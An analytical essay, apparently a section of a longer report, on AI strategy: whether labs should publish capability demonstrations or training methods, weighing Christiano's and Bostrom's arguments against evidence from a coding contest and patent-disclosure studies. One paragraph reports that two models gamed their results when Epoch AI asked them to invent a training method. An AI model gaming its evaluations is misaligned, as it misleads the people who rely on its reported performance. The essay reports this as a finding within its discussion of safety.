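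He also guessed that a day later on is worth about twice as much as a day now. By then researchers will be able to study systems more like the dangerous ones, and governments will be paying more attention. The net effect, measured in today's days, is:

(days given back × value of a later day) − 1 = (0.5 × 2) − 1 = 0

The gain and loss cancel out exactly, but only with these guesses:

| Days given back | A later day is worth 1 | A later day is worth 2 | A later day is worth 4 |
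|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano didn't recommend deliberately speeding up agents, and he thought that speeding up AI as a whole had become harmful on balance. The half-day figure also doesn't apply to all research. If every part of AI advanced by one day, all later progress would come a day earlier. So if advancing neglected areas by a day brings later progress forward by less than a day, advancing well-funded areas by a day must bring it forward by more. He counted improvements in chip quality and supply among the well-funded areas. By this reasoning, a demonstration does more harm if it attracts money to chip factories than if it attracts money to neglected software.

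His main argument for sharing information about capabilities was that people would understand AI better. Developers who underestimate their own systems take too few precautions, he argued, and governments respond mainly to what AI can do. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster AI progress.

He thought politicians and other outsiders would learn more from a published test than a rival's engineers would, because engineers who use language models every day already have a good sense of their abilities. Developers were also already short of chips and trained staff, so more excitement about AI wouldn't speed up development much.

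The problem with this argument is that some of the outsiders control the money. Investors and most of the executives who set research budgets don't train models. Google's engineers knew what language models could do in 2022, but its managers declared a "code red" only after ChatGPT came out. A technical report on an agent's test results would attract far less attention than ChatGPT did, so it would probably have a much smaller effect on investment, but it would also reach fewer politicians.

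### Objections to Christiano's argument

A sudden gain in AI capability saves a fixed amount of time unless it also makes later progress faster. Some AI safety researchers think early progress compounds, so a small gain now becomes a large one later, but this partly confuses capability with time. Suppose AI's capability doubles every year and a discovery suddenly raises it by 10%, which is worth about 50 days of progress. The absolute gain in capability keeps growing afterwards, but AI still reaches each later level only 50 days early. If the discovery instead made progress 10% faster permanently, AI would be six months ahead after five years and a year ahead after ten.

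A demonstration could have that effect by attracting investment in things that last. People who learn to train models during a boom keep their skills, and a chip factory stays useful for years, as the optical fibre laid during the dot-com boom did. Christiano acknowledged that momentum was a complicated question. He thought analysis and the previous ten years of AI both supported his view, but he didn't set out that evidence.

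The excuse that someone else would soon do the same thing is also weaker if laboratories could agree to keep quiet together. If ten laboratories know a useful trick and each expects another to publish it within a month, each can honestly say that its own paper would speed up the field by a month at most. But if all ten kept quiet, the trick might stay secret for years. Christiano's estimate that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence by one to four weeks covers only one company's decision, not an agreement among companies. The fission physicists had this problem in 1939, when Joliot refused to join Szilard's plan partly because he expected others to publish.

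The two sides also disagree about how easily others rediscover ideas. Their main example is chain of thought, the trick of telling a model to "think step by step". Critics say that a small group playing a text adventure game based on GPT-3 knew the trick long before most researchers, and that its slow spread slowed AI progress. Christiano says that several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that it spread slowly because few people had access to the model and the trick didn't yet work very well.

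Later events give some support to both. Chain of thought became the basis of o1, so it was a more important idea than it seemed in 2023. But o1 came out more than two years after researchers published the technique, so knowing about it wasn't enough to build such a model.

Critics also want arguments for speeding up AI to meet a higher standard of proof, because companies make money from faster progress and researchers gain prestige. Christiano replies that keeping the public ignorant of AI's abilities could also end in catastrophe, so neither choice is safe by default.

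### What has happened to agents since 2023

Christiano was right that existing models had a large overhang, as DeepSeek showed when it cheaply turned an ordinary language model into R1. It's less clear that making these gains early slows progress later. The record score kept rising at its new, faster rate from late 2024 until at least June 2026. Progress might have been faster in those years if companies had waited, but there is no sign yet of the half-day slowdown.

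Christiano's reasons for thinking agents were safe have held up less well. He expected them to improve mainly by breaking tasks into steps that people could understand and approve. He also thought they might become as useful as people before they seriously gamed their goals. But R1-Zero learned without examples of human reasoning, and its writing was hard to read. The two models that Epoch AI asked to invent a training method gamed their results while performing far worse than human researchers.

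Agents are also no longer neglected, so improving them now would probably give back less time than it would have in 2023. These changes weaken his case for being relaxed about faster progress on agents more than his case for sharing test results, which he thought was strong enough even without any special advantage for agents.

### Bostrom on openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the original race model, later considered openness more broadly in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He expected a laboratory that chose to publish more to speed AI up only modestly. A rule that forced every developer to publish could even slow it down, because companies invest less in ideas they can't keep to themselves.

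He worried more that open code and open science would bring competitors closer together. Suppose a developer finishes a very powerful AI and needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling it. A developer that is a year ahead can take that time, but a less careful rival may overtake one that is only three months ahead. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay its next model by at least six weeks is a small example. A company with a lead of a few months can wait six weeks and stay ahead, but probably not six months.

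A tight race would also make it hard to use a safety measure that weakens the AI. If a safe version runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a big lead can choose the safe one.

In the race model, teams learn how large the gap between them is, whereas here openness narrows that gap. Publishing a test score mostly reveals the gap, while publishing a training method mostly narrows it, so a laboratory could reasonably publish one and withhold the other.

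Bostrom also saw advantages in a closer race, because it makes one company or a small group less likely to control advanced AI. He favoured openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals, and thought outsiders should be able to help with safety work and supervise a project's plans.

### Who is kept in the dark

Some people who worry about AI expect secret development to resemble the atomic bomb project, which the American government hid from most of Congress but not from Soviet spies. A company can easily keep a result from voters and legislators, but it has more trouble keeping it from a foreign intelligence agency or a rival that hires its staff. If rivals are already working as fast as they can, announcing a result won't speed them up much, while secrecy leaves the public and most of the government with no time to prepare.

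The claim that rivals are already going as fast as they can was wrong in 2022, when Google had a language model but no public chatbot. The claim is more plausible now, because companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres.

To check what a company announces, outsiders need internal measurements or access to the model. Sharing these can show rivals which research to pursue, help them raise money, or let them train on the model's answers. This is why Anthropic let METR publish its conclusion but redacted much of the evidence.

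### A contest with early and late sharing

*"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) describes an experiment that compared how people behave when they see only rivals' results and when they also see how rivals got them. The experiment was a two-week programming contest for 733 people. The task, from Harvard Medical School, was to write a fast and accurate program for analysing genetic sequences. A computer scored every solution, and contestants could keep submitting better ones.

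Boudreau and Lakhani divided the contestants at random into three groups of similar skill. In the early-sharing group, everyone could read and reuse each solution as soon as someone submitted it. In the late-sharing group, the code stayed private until the end, but contestants could see one another's scores throughout. The mixed group kept its code private for the first week and shared it in the second.

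| | Late sharing | Mixed | Early sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a solution | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Solutions submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The late-sharing group had demonstrations but no methods. Its members reported working 14 hours on average, compared with 10 in the early-sharing group, and they tried more approaches. The early-sharing group still produced a much better program, because people kept improving the best code. Of its 33 active members, 30 looked at other people's solutions, reading an average of 34 each.

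The prizes may explain part of the difference in effort. Each group had $1,000 a week in prize money, but in the early-sharing group half of it went to people whose code the winners had built on, so the top prize for a finished program was half as large.

There was also only one group of each kind, and one brilliant programmer could have determined the best score. The mixed group came between the other two on everything except the median, which is reassuring. Boudreau and Lakhani don't expect early sharing to produce the best result in every setting. Their results suggest that early sharing works better when people already know a good approach, and that late sharing works better when nobody does and variety matters more.

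Reasoning models followed a similar pattern: laboratories tried several methods after o1, and many groups used DeepSeek's once it was public.

### Earlier publication of patents

A change in American patent law provides evidence on a much larger scale. The US patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. Under a law passed in 1999, it began publishing most new applications 18 months after filing. This made inventions public about a year and a half sooner, according to the 2023 version of a study by Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu.

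Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared 316,563 American applications with European applications for the same inventions. Europe had published applications after 18 months since the 1970s, so the new law didn't affect the European versions. After the change:

- The American patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years.
- The average wait for those citations was 25 to 29% shorter.
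- Very similar patents overlapped less, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests less duplicated research.
- American patenting rose by 6.2%.

Companies also seem to have spent more on research. Those in fields with longer publication delays before the law gained more from it, and a company's research spending rose by 4% for every additional 16 months by which the law sped up publication. With the exponent of 0.5 used earlier, that would make research about 2% faster.

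Anyone could already read the European patent applications for these inventions, so the study probably underestimates what happens when a completely secret invention becomes public. But citations may exaggerate how much inventors learned, because patent examiners add many of them. Licensing is a better sign that people used the information. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* reports that companies licensed biomedical inventions about 10 months sooner after the law took effect.

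This evidence may not apply to a rule requiring AI companies to publish their methods. An inventor whose patent application becomes public can still get the patent and charge others for using the invention. An AI company that publishes a training technique often has no practical way to stop rivals from using it, so such a rule could reduce investment even though the patent law didn't.

### Patents the government kept secret

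During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 applications secret, and it lifted the orders together when the war ended. An invention from 1940 could therefore stay secret for years longer than one from 1945. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), citing an early draft of a study by the economist Daniel Gross, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940. Differences between the technologies of 1940 and 1945 could explain some of that gap.

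*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) also found that companies under many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, and that this shift lasted until at least 1960. Some companies stopped patenting for a time, especially those outside the wartime research effort. But secrecy does seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended.

*Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) studied secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets the government keep inventions secret for national security reasons. The study matched secret patents with similar public ones and found that far fewer later inventions built on the secret ones. The gap persisted after the government lifted the orders, much as research on Celera's genes continued to lag after the company's restrictions ended. However, officials choose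 which inventions to keep secret, so the secret patents may have differed from the public ones in ways the data don't record.

These studies are the best evidence that secrecy can slow a field down. A slowdown is undesirable for most inventions, but some people want one for AI. However, the orders hid inventions completely, so the studies don't show what would happen if an AI laboratory announced a result and kept only the method secret.

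### What the choice depends on

A laboratory's decision to publish or withhold depends first on what it would reveal. The public learns from test scores what AI can do, and rivals get a target. Publishing a training method also helps rivals reach that target sooner, and few people outside AI companies can use the method. So the case for publishing scores is stronger than the case for publishing methods, except when the method makes AI safer. Even publishing a score can do harm if it leads investors to fund a neglected approach.

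The effect of a demonstration also depends on how close the rivals are. If a laboratory shows that it is far ahead, rivals have less reason to cut corners. If they are level, the same demonstration may make everyone less careful, especially if a small lead would decide the race. Publishing methods is riskier than demonstrating a capability because it can help rivals catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models countries that can use a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the countries are only moderately hostile, or the lagging country is weak, the lagging country uses the technology only if it catches up. A published method could help it do that.

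*The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which a leader shares some of its discoveries with a rival, and the rival agrees not to pursue a particular dangerous technology. When being first is very valuable, the bargain works only for certain sizes of the gap between leader and rival.

The people who need the information may not need it to be published. A regulator can read the details in confidence, and software companies can fix security flaws before anyone else hears about them, as Anthropic arranged with Mythos. Sharing information confidentially helps rivals much less than publishing it. But politicians are more likely to act when voters are worried, and voters can't respond to a report they haven't seen.
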